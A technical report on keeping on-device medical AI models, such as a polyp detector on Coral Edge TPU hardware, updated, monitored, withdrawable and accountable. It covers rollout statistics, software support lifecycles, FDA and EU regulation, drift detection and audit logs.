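The calculation assumes that the maker notices every case. If only half of the faulty devices send a report, the first group has to be twice as large, about 3,000. The maker also needs to know how often devices fail without an update. If 1 in 500 fails in an ordinary week, three failures among 1,500 updated devices are no evidence against the new version. Some faults also take time to appear. A program that slowly fills the storage may run well for two weeks and then stop.

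Choosing the first group of devices carefully can help reveal faults more than making the group larger. Suppose 2% of the fleet uses an older board, and the new version fails on one in ten of those boards. That is 1 device in 500 across the fleet, so a random group would need about 1,500 devices for a 95% chance of including a failure. If the maker picks only older boards, 29 are enough for the same chance. The first group should therefore include enough devices of every board type, runtime version and camera. If it includes only the maker's friendliest customers with the newest equipment, the maker may miss faults that affect other devices until the full release.

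Crashes and failed self-tests are easy to count, but a small loss of sensitivity is much harder to detect in the field and requires the monitoring methods described in the next section.

### Several versions in service at once

Suppose 10% of the devices in a fleet of 10,000 miss each release, independently of whether they missed earlier ones, and a device that comes back online installs the newest version. After several releases, about 9,000 devices would have the newest version, 900 the one before, 90 the one before that, and 10 older versions.

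The same devices tend to miss every release. If 300 units never go online, all 300 keep their factory version unless a technician updates them. Devices on that version may then be the largest group after the up-to-date ones. Muthu cites research on edge systems that found some embedded devices in use are more than five years old.

Devices in two examination rooms of the same hospital may run different versions of a model and so mark different lesions, even if the equipment is identical. The version number should appear on the screen and in every complaint and examination record. Without that number, the maker can't tell whether a missed lesion points to a fault in the current version or a fault it has already corrected.

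Old versions also complicate later updates. A device that has missed three releases may go directly from version 10 to version 14, so the maker has to test that jump as well as the normal step from 13 to 14. If version 14 needs a file that version 12 added, the update package must include that file. The maker can require a device to install an intermediate version first, but then has to keep that version available and safe to install.

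### Withdrawing a model from a device that nobody can reach

If a model turns out to be dangerous, the maker can remotely restore an earlier version on connected devices or switch off the marks. For devices that aren't connected, it can write to the hospitals, telephone them or send a technician. A hospital may have sold its unit or moved it to another clinic, so the maker needs an up-to-date list of owners.

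The maker can also build in a time limit before it sells the device. With licence expiry, the model stops on a fixed date unless the owner installs a new licence. With a required check-in, the device must receive a signed message from the maker at a set interval, such as every 30 days. The maker can then withdraw a model by stopping the messages, and every device will stop running it within 30 days. Both methods work only if the owner can't set the device's clock back.

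A shorter limit on time offline makes withdrawal faster but stops more healthy devices. Suppose that each year 1% of units lose their connection for more than seven days, and 0.1% for more than 30 days. In a fleet of 10,000, a seven-day limit would stop about 100 healthy units a year, while a 30-day limit would stop about 10. These rates are invented, and a maker would have to measure its own.

The harm from withdrawing a model depends on the product. A clinic can carry on without its polyp detector, but a fall detector running an old model with a known weakness may well be safer than one with no model.

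A check-in also makes the device depend on a network and on the maker's server again. If the maker goes bankrupt and the server shuts down, every unit in the example will stop within a month. An attacker who takes over the server or its signing key could stop them all.

A careful design reduces these risks. The unit can warn staff ten days before the limit and accept a new licence from a USB stick. It should never stop during an examination. The design could also let staff keep the unit running for a short time in an emergency, with a clear warning on the screen and an entry in the log. The maker can deposit a final licence with an independent party, which would release it if the company closed. Before buying, a hospital should ask about these provisions and about who may order a withdrawal, since that person can switch off equipment in its examination rooms.

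### Support for the first Coral boards

A maker can update its devices only while someone maintains the underlying software. It can be hard to find out how long that maintenance will last, as it was with the first generation of Coral boards.

pi3g's *2000 x Coral SoM 1 GB available!* attributes the end of the System-on-Module to problems with memory supply and with the board support package, the low-level software that starts a board and connects its hardware to the operating system. The Edge TPU is still available in other forms. Mouser's *Coral Accelerator Cards* lists 1,255 cards with two Edge TPUs in stock, and 443 of the small modules that a manufacturer can solder onto its own board, with another 1,000 due in 2027.

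Google's promised end-of-life notices would give little help with updates. Google Coral's *Mini PCIe Accelerator* states that a notice will include the announcement date, the last date for buying the product and the deadline for final orders, but it does not commit Google to saying when security updates will end. Google describes the Coral NPU as an evolution of its strategy rather than a direct replacement for the old products.

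The operating system is the weakest part. The Dev Board and the System-on-Module run Mendel, Google's version of Debian. *Updates from Coral* (Mendonça, 2019) announced Mendel 4.0, with Debian 10, Linux kernel 4.14 and Python 3.7. In April 2022, when the Stack Overflow user ChethanSuresh asked about newer kernels, a Coral support account replied that "Mendel development has been frozen". Free support ended for Python 3.7 in June 2023, for the kernel in January 2024 and for Debian 10 in June 2024. Unless someone else supplies fixes, any security hole found since support ended will remain on boards running this software.

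The Python library, PyCoral, is in a similar state. Its last release was in July 2021, according to GitPedia's *Pycoral*. That release added support for Python 3.9, which stopped receiving security updates in October 2025. Google Coral has archived PyCoral on GitHub, so the code remains available but nobody can submit changes to it there. Jeff Geerling's *Google Coral TPU M.2 Accelerator A+E Key* warns that Python 3.11, which comes with version 12 of the Raspberry Pi's operating system, is too new for PyCoral.

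PyCoral makes the Edge TPU easier to use, but programs don't need it. They can use TensorFlow Lite and the Edge TPU runtime alone, in Python or C++. Google has not archived the runtime's code, and *Edge TPU Ecosystem Research*, a technical reference by an independent developer, lists the runtime as compatible with TensorFlow 2.16.1, released in 2024.

The volunteer developer feranick offers runtime builds for TensorFlow versions up to 2.19.1 in *Releases*. Another volunteer, tlemarchand, packages the driver for accelerator cards in *google-coral-dkms*, with the fixes that Linux 6.12 and later need. This software keeps many home systems running, but tlemarchand provides the driver package "as-is", without any guarantee. A medical manufacturer that used it would have to check and maintain the code itself.

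The Frigate project, which makes a popular program for home security cameras, no longer recommends Coral for new installations unless they need very low power or can't use another accelerator. That is sensible advice for a new product with a planned life of ten years. A company that already has Edge TPU cards in the field can keep them and move the host computers to a maintained version of Linux, if it can maintain the driver. This is harder for a company that built its product on the System-on-Module, because the processor, the Edge TPU and the board support package come as one unit.

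### Whether an old model can still be rebuilt

Suppose a team finds in 2026 that a polyp detector from 2021 misses flat lesions, and wants to retrain it for the same devices. The 2026 tests by Vergani and colleagues showed that the compiler still works, but it runs only on Linux computers with Intel-type processors. On other computers, the team can use Coral's web version through Google's Colab service, but only as long as Google keeps it running.

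The compiled model must also suit the runtime on the old devices. *Edge TPU Ecosystem Research* lists the defaults:

| Compiler version | Runtime version the model needs by default |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 12 |
| 2.1 to 15 | 13 |
| 16 | 14 |

If the old devices have runtime 13, the team has to compile for that version and can't use operations that need runtime 14.

If the team also wants to update the runtime, it may have to recreate a model from 2021 in a newer version of TensorFlow and repeat all its accuracy tests. For the volunteer build for TensorFlow 2.19.1, feranick specifies models from TensorFlow 2.11.1 or later, and a 2021 model is older than that.

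The team can avoid much of this work by saving a complete copy of the build computer as a virtual machine when it first releases the product. The copy should contain the converter, compiler, Python libraries and calibration images. Once a year, the team should check that the virtual machine still starts and produces a working file. A list of version numbers is not enough, because Google may remove the old packages from its download server.

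### Changes that regulators allow without a new review

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new application if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a polyp detector could easily do so. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

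Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) covers the FDA's first final guidance on these plans for AI software, issued in December 2024. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, calls that text "initial guidance", although it was already final. The edition on the FDA's page, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It also explains how the plans work in each of the three main types of application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

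A plan has three parts. The manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a polyp detector, it might plan to retrain the model with images from two more makes of endoscopy unit. It could promise to release the retrained model only if sensitivity stays above 90% and false alarms don't increase on a test set the developers have never used for training. For an Edge TPU product, the tests should run the compiled file on the device.

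If the new model misses the target, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A plan to improve polyp detection wouldn't cover adding a function that tells doctors which polyps they can leave in place. That is a new medical use, so the manufacturer would have to apply again.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe correctly to image the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes.

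European rules give manufacturers less certainty than American ones. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer reports a planned substantial change to its notified body, the independent organisation that certifies its products. The notified body then decides whether it has to assess the change before release. As adopted in 2017, the regulation has no direct equivalent of the American plan.

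Products still sold under certificates from the older European directives face a stricter rule: they lose their temporary right to stay on the market if their design or purpose changes significantly. European guidance generally treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, but not a security fix or a minor bug fix. A manufacturer may therefore hesitate to replace a weak model, because it might then have to certify the whole product again.

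The EU's AI Act is closer to the American approach. If a provider describes a change in advance and includes it in the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification under that Act. A medical device manufacturer must still follow the Medical Device Regulation's rules on changes.

### Duties to supply security updates

The FDA generally doesn't require a new application for a change that only strengthens a medical device's security. Under an American law in effect since March 2023, an application for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must include a plan for finding and correcting security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so even a USB port can be enough. The manufacturer must also provide regular updates and correct critical weaknesses as soon as possible.

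A company that applied today with a device based on Mendel would have to explain how it will fix weaknesses in a kernel whose developers stopped maintaining it in 2024. It could pay a specialist to fix them or move to another operating system. Keeping the device off the hospital's network would reduce the risk but wouldn't remove the duty.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers products they sold before that date. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

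The Act excludes products under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own, more general security requirements. It therefore covers a home camera with an Edge TPU but not an endoscopy unit with the same chip. It also appears to cover a Coral USB Accelerator sold on its own, because the accelerator exchanges data with a computer. If so, the manufacturer will have to state when security support ends for any unit that enters the European market after 11 December 2027. Google's product pages do not give an end date.

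## Monitoring performance when data stays on the device

When a model runs in an examination room and the images stay there, its maker knows only the measurements the device sends back, which engineers call telemetry. The maker has to plan these measurements before release, because the device can send only what its software calculates.

Telemetry can answer some questions about a model much more easily than others.

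| Question | Evidence | Does it need a confirmed diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the device running? | Regular messages, self-test results, time per frame | No |
| Have the inputs changed? | Brightness, sharpness, type of endoscope | No |
| Have the outputs changed? | Confidence scores, number and length of marks | No |
| Are the answers right? | Comparison with pathology or an expert's review | Yes |

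A label is a confirmed right answer. Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answers. Drift can make a model less accurate, but does not always do so.

### What a device can report about itself

The simplest telemetry is a heartbeat, a short message that the device sends at a fixed interval, such as once a day. It can contain the device's number, the versions of the model and runtime, the result of the last self-test, the typical time per frame and the number of examinations since the last message. At 300 bytes each, daily heartbeats from 10,000 devices total 3 MB per day.

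The maker learns most from missing heartbeats, so its server needs a list of every device sold to detect them. The maker should also call the staff if a unit sends a heartbeat every day but has recorded no examinations for two weeks, since they may have switched off the marks because of false alarms.

The device can monitor the images and the answers by calculating a summary of each examination: the average brightness, the share of blurred frames, the spread of confidence scores, and the number and length of the marks. A 25-minute colonoscopy at 60 frames a second has 90,000 frames, but its summary fits into about a kilobyte.

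*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes an early tool for recording what a model does on an edge device. The developer adds a few lines of code, and the tool logs the input, output and time for each frame. It then runs the same data through a correct reference program on a workstation and looks for the first step where the device's results differ from the reference. The tool has an interface for the Edge TPU, but the team tested it on two Pixel phones. Logging added at most 3 milliseconds and 0.41 kilobytes per frame.

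The tool exposed errors that produce no warning. Swapping red and blue in a classifier's input images cut its accuracy by 7 to 19%, and rotating the images 90 degrees cut it by 21 to 39%. Qiu and colleagues also compared the models layer by layer and found two faulty 8-bit operations in TensorFlow Lite, which had reduced some MobileNet models to 0% accuracy. They reported both to the developers.

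Layer-by-layer logs are too large for routine use, at 44 to 177 MB for the 8-bit models in the test. On an Edge TPU, the host can't read the results between layers anyway. Even the small log of 0.41 kilobytes per frame would reach 37 MB for a 25-minute examination. At ten examinations a day, these small logs would fill the Dev Board's 8 GB of storage in about three weeks. A video device should therefore keep summaries and save details only for selected moments.

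### Testing whether the images have changed

A distance test compares recent summaries with those from a period when the device worked well. The commonly used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, a clinic could record the average brightness of each examination, on a scale from 0 to 255, and compare the first 200 values with the latest 200.

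| Examinations with brightness up to | First 200 | Latest 200 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| 100 | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| 150 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 200 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 255 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The distance is the largest gap, 0.20. For samples of n and m examinations, the limit that chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time is:

limit = 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

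With 200 examinations in each group, the limit is 0.136. The gap exceeds it, so the test raises an alarm. The pictures have become brighter, perhaps because the clinic bought a new lamp. With only 50 examinations in each group, the limit would be 0.272, and the test would not detect the same gap.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 20,000 examinations in each group, a gap of 1.4 percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm, although it will rarely matter to a patient. The maker should also not count frames as separate observations. The 90,000 frames of one colonoscopy share the same patient and lighting, so treating them as independent would set off alarms constantly.

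Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A clinic that tests five measures every month runs 60 tests a year and can expect three false alarms. Replacing 1.36 with 1.95 reduces the false-alarm rate to about one in a thousand tests. The limit in the example then rises to 0.195, and the result for the brighter pictures still exceeds it.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the model may still be just as accurate if, for example, the pictures are only brighter. A model can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm. If doctors start to treat a kind of flat lesion that they used to leave alone, the right answers change while the images stay the same, and no test of the images can detect that. Some changes are easier to record than to infer, so the device should report settings such as the endoscopy unit's sharpening and contrast if it can read them.

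### Finding the cause across many devices

An alarm from one device is weak evidence, but the same alarm from many devices with something in common can point to a cause. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) presents a system based on this idea for models on phones. The final version (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appeared at a computer-systems conference, but the results here come from the 2023 preprint.

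The phone flags an image as drifted if the model's highest class probability is below 0.9. This check takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probability. The team rejected methods that need a second model, a collection of drifted images, or backpropagation, which some compressed models don't support.

The flags are noisy, so an individual flag gives the maker very little information. In a test where half the images were normal and half altered, the best F1 score was 0.73. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered images that the detector flags. A detector that flagged every image would have scored 0.67.

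Nazar therefore collects the flags in a central log, with the time, place, device and weather. Hao and colleagues illustrate the analysis with five entries, three of them flagged:

| Place | Weather | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | Yes |
| New York | Snow | Yes |
| Helsinki | Snow | Yes |

Both snow entries have a flag, compared with one of the three clear-weather entries, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. New York is also a possible cause, with flags on two of its three entries. The system then removes the flags that snow explains and checks again. Only one of New York's three entries still has a flag, which is below the minimum of 51%, so the system drops New York and keeps snow as the cause. For an endoscopy fleet, the columns could be the hospital, the make of endoscope and the model version.

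In tests with artificial rain, snow and fog, the analysis identified the causes perfectly in seven of eight scenarios. The analysis can find only causes that the log records. If one manufacturer's lenses are faulty and the log doesn't list the lens, it may attribute the problem to a place or a phone model instead.

Nazar also uploads 1% of the images and uses them to adapt the model to each cause without labels. In a test with 16 kinds of altered images plus normal ones, where the causes were given in advance, adapting separately to each raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 61.5%. Adapting one model to everything reached only 42.4%. A wrong diagnosis would hurt accuracy, because a model adapted to fog scored 66.7% on foggy images but 26.8% on normal ones.

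The adaptation works by making the model more confident, but the detector relies on low confidence to raise an alarm. After adaptation, it flagged altered images no more often than normal ones. Accuracy also rose in these tests, but a manufacturer without labels couldn't tell that from the lack of alarms. A medical manufacturer could use the log and the search for causes, but it should test every adapted model before release.

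The design would also need changes for video. The wildlife-photo test assumed an average of two images a day from each device, with one log entry per image. The database accepts over 120,000 entries a second, which is enough for 2,000 devices at 60 frames a second. A fleet of 10,000 endoscopy units would have to send one entry per examination instead of one per frame.

### Drift detectors from 2025 and 2026

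Several newer methods try to tie alarms more closely to real losses of accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, which samples several plausible versions of the model's last layer and measures how often their answers disagree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how the model should handle the new images. The operator sets the false-alarm rate in advance, and the device doesn't need to store the training data. Beyond ordinary inference, D3M needs only some extra computation on the last layer, so it could suit an Edge TPU if the main processor runs that layer.

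Even a good detector needs a rule for when to act. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) weighs the benefit of catching true drift against the burden of unnecessary updates. If an investigation costs €5,000 and leaving a real fault for another month costs €50,000, investigating is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault exceeds 10%. The paper's two detectors reached F1 scores of up to 0.94 for locating devices by their radio signals and up to 1.00 for finding faulty links. These scores don't apply to endoscopy images, which are very different from radio measurements.

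*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) uses the behaviour of a car's driver as a substitute for labels. The device saves doubtful cases in a local buffer, chosen because the driver and the model disagree or because the input looks unfamiliar. It triggers an update when it detects drift, when the buffer is full, or when a set time has passed without drift. To detect drift, it can use a moving average that gives recent events more weight:

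new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result

With λ = 0.1 and an average disagreement of 5%, one further disagreement raises the average to 14.5%, and a second in a row raises it to 23%. The effect of an isolated disagreement soon fades, but a series pushes the average past the alarm limit. An endoscopy unit could use the same method to track how often the doctor dismisses a mark, though the doctor can also be wrong.

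### How many confirmed cases a fall in sensitivity takes

None of these methods measures sensitivity. To measure it, the maker needs confirmed cases, and more of them than a single clinic may see in years.

Suppose a detector had a sensitivity of 95% at release, and the maker wants to know if it falls to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The required number of confirmed cases is:

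n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.95 and p₁ is 0.90. The factor 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. This gives (0.359 + 0.253)² / 0.0025, or about 150 cases. Among 150 lesions, the original detector would miss seven or eight on average, and the weakened one would miss 15.

Misses come in whole numbers, so the maker can't hit both targets exactly. An alarm set at 12 misses would have an 83% chance of catching a fall to 90%, but also a 7% chance of going off if nothing had changed. Setting it at 13 misses lowers these chances to 75% and 4%.

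If 1% of patients have the disease, 150 cases require 15,000 examinations.

| Clinics that share results | Examinations a year | Time to reach 150 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 20,000 | 9 months |
| 100 | 200,000 | 4 weeks |

A single clinic would probably have replaced the model, or the whole device, before it had an answer. The wait is much shorter for a common finding. If doctors find adenomas in 40% of patients, a clinic would see 150 patients with an adenoma in about ten weeks.

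The calculation treats the original 95% as exactly known. If the maker must measure sensitivity in the field both before and after a change, it needs about 340 cases in each period. A maker that runs a separate test at the 5% significance level each month also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for replacing occasional manual checks with tests that control such errors and need few labels.

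Pooling also delays detection of a fault that affects only some clinics. If sensitivity falls to 90% in 20 of 100 clinics, the pooled figure falls only to 94%, and detecting that takes about 3,100 cases, or 19 months. If the maker knows from the version number in the heartbeat that those 20 clinics share a model version, it can test them separately, which takes 150 cases, or four and a half months.

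### Cases that never reach the count

Devices that send no telemetry are often old, offline or faulty. If they differ from the devices that report, collecting more data from the reporting devices won't reveal the difference. Suppose 9,000 devices report and 1% of them have a fault, while 1,000 don't report and 10% of those have it. The maker sees a fault rate of 1%, but the true rate is 1.9%. Visiting even 50 randomly chosen devices from the second group would give the maker some idea of the gap.

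Pathology has a similar gap, because pathologists examine only tissue that a doctor has removed. Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas, and *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports a miss rate of 34% for flat ones. A lesion that both the doctor and the software overlook never appears in the records as an error.

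The resulting bias can be large. The table shows the sensitivity a hospital would calculate from its pathology records if doctors removed 95% of the adenomas the software marks.

| True sensitivity of the software | If doctors find half of the unmarked adenomas | If doctors find a fifth of the unmarked adenomas |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.5% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 88.4% | 95.0% |

In the bottom right-hand case, the software misses one adenoma in five but still appears to find 95% of them. The software looks better the more doctors rely on its marks, so pathology records are least reliable in the clinics where a fault would do the most harm.

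The adenoma detection rate avoids part of this problem, because it counts patients with an adenoma whether or not the software marked it. But it measures the doctor and the software together. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With computer-aided detection, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. If a clinic moved its software to afternoon procedures, its detection rate could therefore fall by ten points even though the model had not changed.

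An independent review of cases the model did not flag would show which ones it missed. For software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection. This is slow when the disease is rare. In 10,000 examinations with 100 diseased patients, a model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity leaves about 8,900 patients unflagged, five of whom have the disease. A reviewer would have to check nearly 1,800 of these examinations, on average, to find one miss.

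Random uploads have the same weakness. A 1% sample of those 10,000 examinations contains 100 patients, only one of them diseased. The device can improve on this by keeping more of the cases just below the alarm threshold, where misses are more likely, plus a small random sample to catch confident errors. The analyst then has to weight each case to reflect its chance of selection. The problem is most serious for a swallowed capsule that transmits only suspicious frames, because the frames it missed are lost and can't be sampled.

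### Combining results without sharing patients' records

A hundred clinics can add up their results without telling anyone their individual figures. Suppose clinics A, B and C have counted 4, 7 and 2 missed lesions. Each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. With 50 for A and B, 18 for A and C, and 31 for B and C, the clinics send these values:

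| Clinic | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 50 + 18 | 72 |
| B | 7 − 50 + 31 | −12 |
| C | 2 − 18 − 31 | −47 |

The random numbers cancel, and the three values add up to 13. If a clinic goes offline halfway through, its numbers no longer cancel, so a working system needs a way to recover.

An exact total can still reveal something about a patient. If the total was 12 yesterday and only one new patient has joined the count, a total of 13 shows that the software missed that patient's lesion. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random number to the total. With a common setting, the random number has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and adding or removing one patient's data changes the probability of any published total by a factor of at most about 2.7.

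The effect of the noise depends heavily on who adds it. If the service that sums the values adds it once, a standard deviation of 1.4 barely affects a test that has to distinguish seven or eight misses from 15. If each of 100 clinics adds its own noise because it doesn't trust the service, the combined standard deviation is 14, and noise that large hides the difference. The maker would then need about 800 cases instead of 150, and the test would take nearly five months instead of four weeks. These figures assume that each clinic reports once and that the number of confirmed cases needs no noise.

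*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* is a simulation-based feasibility study of a shared monitoring service for radiology software. In a federated system, each hospital processes its own data and sends only results, but the hospitals still have to confirm diagnoses in the same way. If one hospital counts every polyp and another counts only those larger than 5 millimetres, their total is hard to interpret, however well the system protects it.

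### A log that stays in the hospital

Keeping data in the building protects patients, but each restriction removes some of the evidence that the maker could use to find a fault.

| What leaves the hospital | What the maker can find out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Faults that a customer notices and reports |
| Heartbeats | Devices that have stopped or run an old version |
| A summary of each examination | Changes in the images or in the number of marks |
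| Totals of confirmed cases and misses | A fall in measured sensitivity, but not its cause |
| Selected video with diagnoses | Which lesions the model misses, and often why |

A server's operator would have the images from all the clinics in one place, but would still have to get the diagnoses from the hospitals.

A local log is a reasonable compromise. The device or a hospital server records each examination, the model version, the marks and some video. An auditor can open the log after a complaint or for a yearly check. The hospital adds the pathology result when it arrives, often days later, so each entry needs an examination number to match it to the result.

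Storage is affordable if the log is on a hospital server. Virgo's compressed video is estimated at 11 million bits a second, so a ten-second clip takes about 14 MB. For 2,000 examinations a year, ten clips from each would take 275 GB, and complete recordings at 2 GB each would take 4 TB. Some clips should come from random moments when the model marked nothing, or the auditor will see only what it marked.

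The auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the log. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point. If the daily heartbeat sends the latest hash to the maker, the auditor can compare the log with that hash to detect later changes by the hospital, and the maker never sees the log's contents. The hash can't prove that an entry was true when the device wrote it. The next section covers who has the legal right to demand access.

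*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that keeps this kind of record inside the hospital. It logs the input, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every inference. Clinicians can agree or disagree with the answer, correct it, or report a poor image. A new model first runs in silent mode, where clinicians don't see its answers. Silent mode also helps measure sensitivity, because the model's marks can't influence which lesions the doctor finds. The platform reports results by age, sex, ethnicity and imaging method. This can reveal faults that don't show in the average, but it requires confirmed cases for each group.

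### How often anyone monitors medical AI

Hospitals report more monitoring than product documents suggest. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey on predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% said they did so for all or most.

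Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and put the share of hospitals that monitored most or all of their models at 53.3%. They counted a wider group of users, including hospitals whose models weren't connected to their patient records. Only about half of the hospitals contacted answered the survey, and "monitoring" could mean anything from continuous statistical testing to a yearly meeting.

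Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after release. To monitor a tool without such a plan, a hospital has to design the method itself.

Accounts from radiology suggest that monitoring is often basic. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did no monitoring, mostly because their software was still in early trials. A fairly common method was to compare the software's results with radiologists' written reports by hand. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that the clinic recently increased its monitoring of them. They found few practical reports from other hospitals to learn from.

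Shared monitoring services are starting to appear. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* lists Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme that tracks how algorithms perform in real use. However, the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only a few studies of live monitoring, mainly from radiology and similar services in rich countries.

Use is growing faster than this evidence. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 55% of American hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Most bought it from a company other than their patient-record supplier, so a monitoring tool built into the record system may not cover it. The hospital surveys covered types of software but not where the model runs, so they don't show how many endoscopy units have a local model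 that someone monitors.

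## Who can inspect, stop or answer for a model on local devices

Suppose a doctor uses a polyp detector during a colonoscopy and finds nothing, but two years later the patient has cancer in a part of the colon that was examined. The patient wants to know whether the detector missed an early growth, and why. One company could hold most of the evidence if the model ran on the maker's server, but if it ran on a unit in the examination room, several organisations may each hold part of the evidence, and some of it may never have been recorded.

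### What each party can see and change

| Party | Model on the maker's server | Model on a local device | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Supplies processors and sees no results | Supplies the chip, compiler and driver, and sees no results | Its contract with the device maker |
| Model developer | Can study real cases if the device maker shares them | Sees nothing after delivery unless others send it data | The training and test records it handed over |
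| Device maker | Can see every query and correct or stop the model for everyone | Sees telemetry and can change only the devices it reaches | The safety of the whole product |
| Hospital | Can stop using the service but can't keep an old version | Holds the unit and its log, and can unplug it or refuse an update | Proper use, trained staff and reporting |
| Doctor | Sees the marks and can ignore them | Sees the marks and can ignore them | The examination and the diagnosis |
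| Regulator | Can demand the records from one company | May have to collect records from many hospitals | Approval and enforcement |

One company often fills several of these roles. In the EU's AI Act, the company that sells a system under its own name is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. A hospital that substantially modifies the system, for example by loading its own model, takes on the provider's duties. It could hardly make such a change if the model ran on someone else's server.

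The AI Act also requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches punishable by fines. The rule exempts tools and components published under a free, open-source licence. A device maker that relies on a volunteer's driver for the Edge TPU can read the code, but no supplier is obliged to explain it.

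A European directive on defective products gives patients who sue a separate route. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can only disclose evidence it has, so the directive helps patients less if nobody kept a log.

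### Tracing a missed lesion

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion never came into view | The video of the examination | Hospital |
| The device marked it and the doctor overlooked the mark | A log of the marks, matched to the video | Hospital |
| The unit was running an old model | The version number in the examination record | Hospital, and the device maker if the unit sends heartbeats |
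| The original model can't recognise this kind of lesion | The original model's answer on the same frames | Model developer |
| Conversion changed the answer | The compiled file's answer on the same frames | Device maker |
| A hardware fault changed the answer | A difference between the logged score and a repeat on a healthy device | Hospital and device maker together |

Almost every row depends on the video or the log, and the hospital may have deleted both. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the cancer in the example appeared after two years. It also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which for colonoscopy should mean years. At the rates estimated earlier, ten years of short clips would fill about 2.75 terabytes, and complete recordings would fill about 40 terabytes. A hospital can afford to store the clips, but they may not include the missed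 lesion.

One missed lesion doesn't prove that a detector is defective. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% misses one lesion in twenty even when it works as its maker promised. Only a large number of confirmed cases can show that its sensitivity has fallen.

### European duties and their dates

A polyp detector is in class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, because doctors use its output for diagnosis. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising official guidance, lists all devices in these classes as high-risk under the AI Act. Software that a hospital makes for its own use is not normally high-risk, so a hospital that builds its own detector on a Coral board could avoid most of the Act's duties.

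The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a voluntary template for plans to monitor systems after sale |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |
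| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities, even if their design is unchanged |

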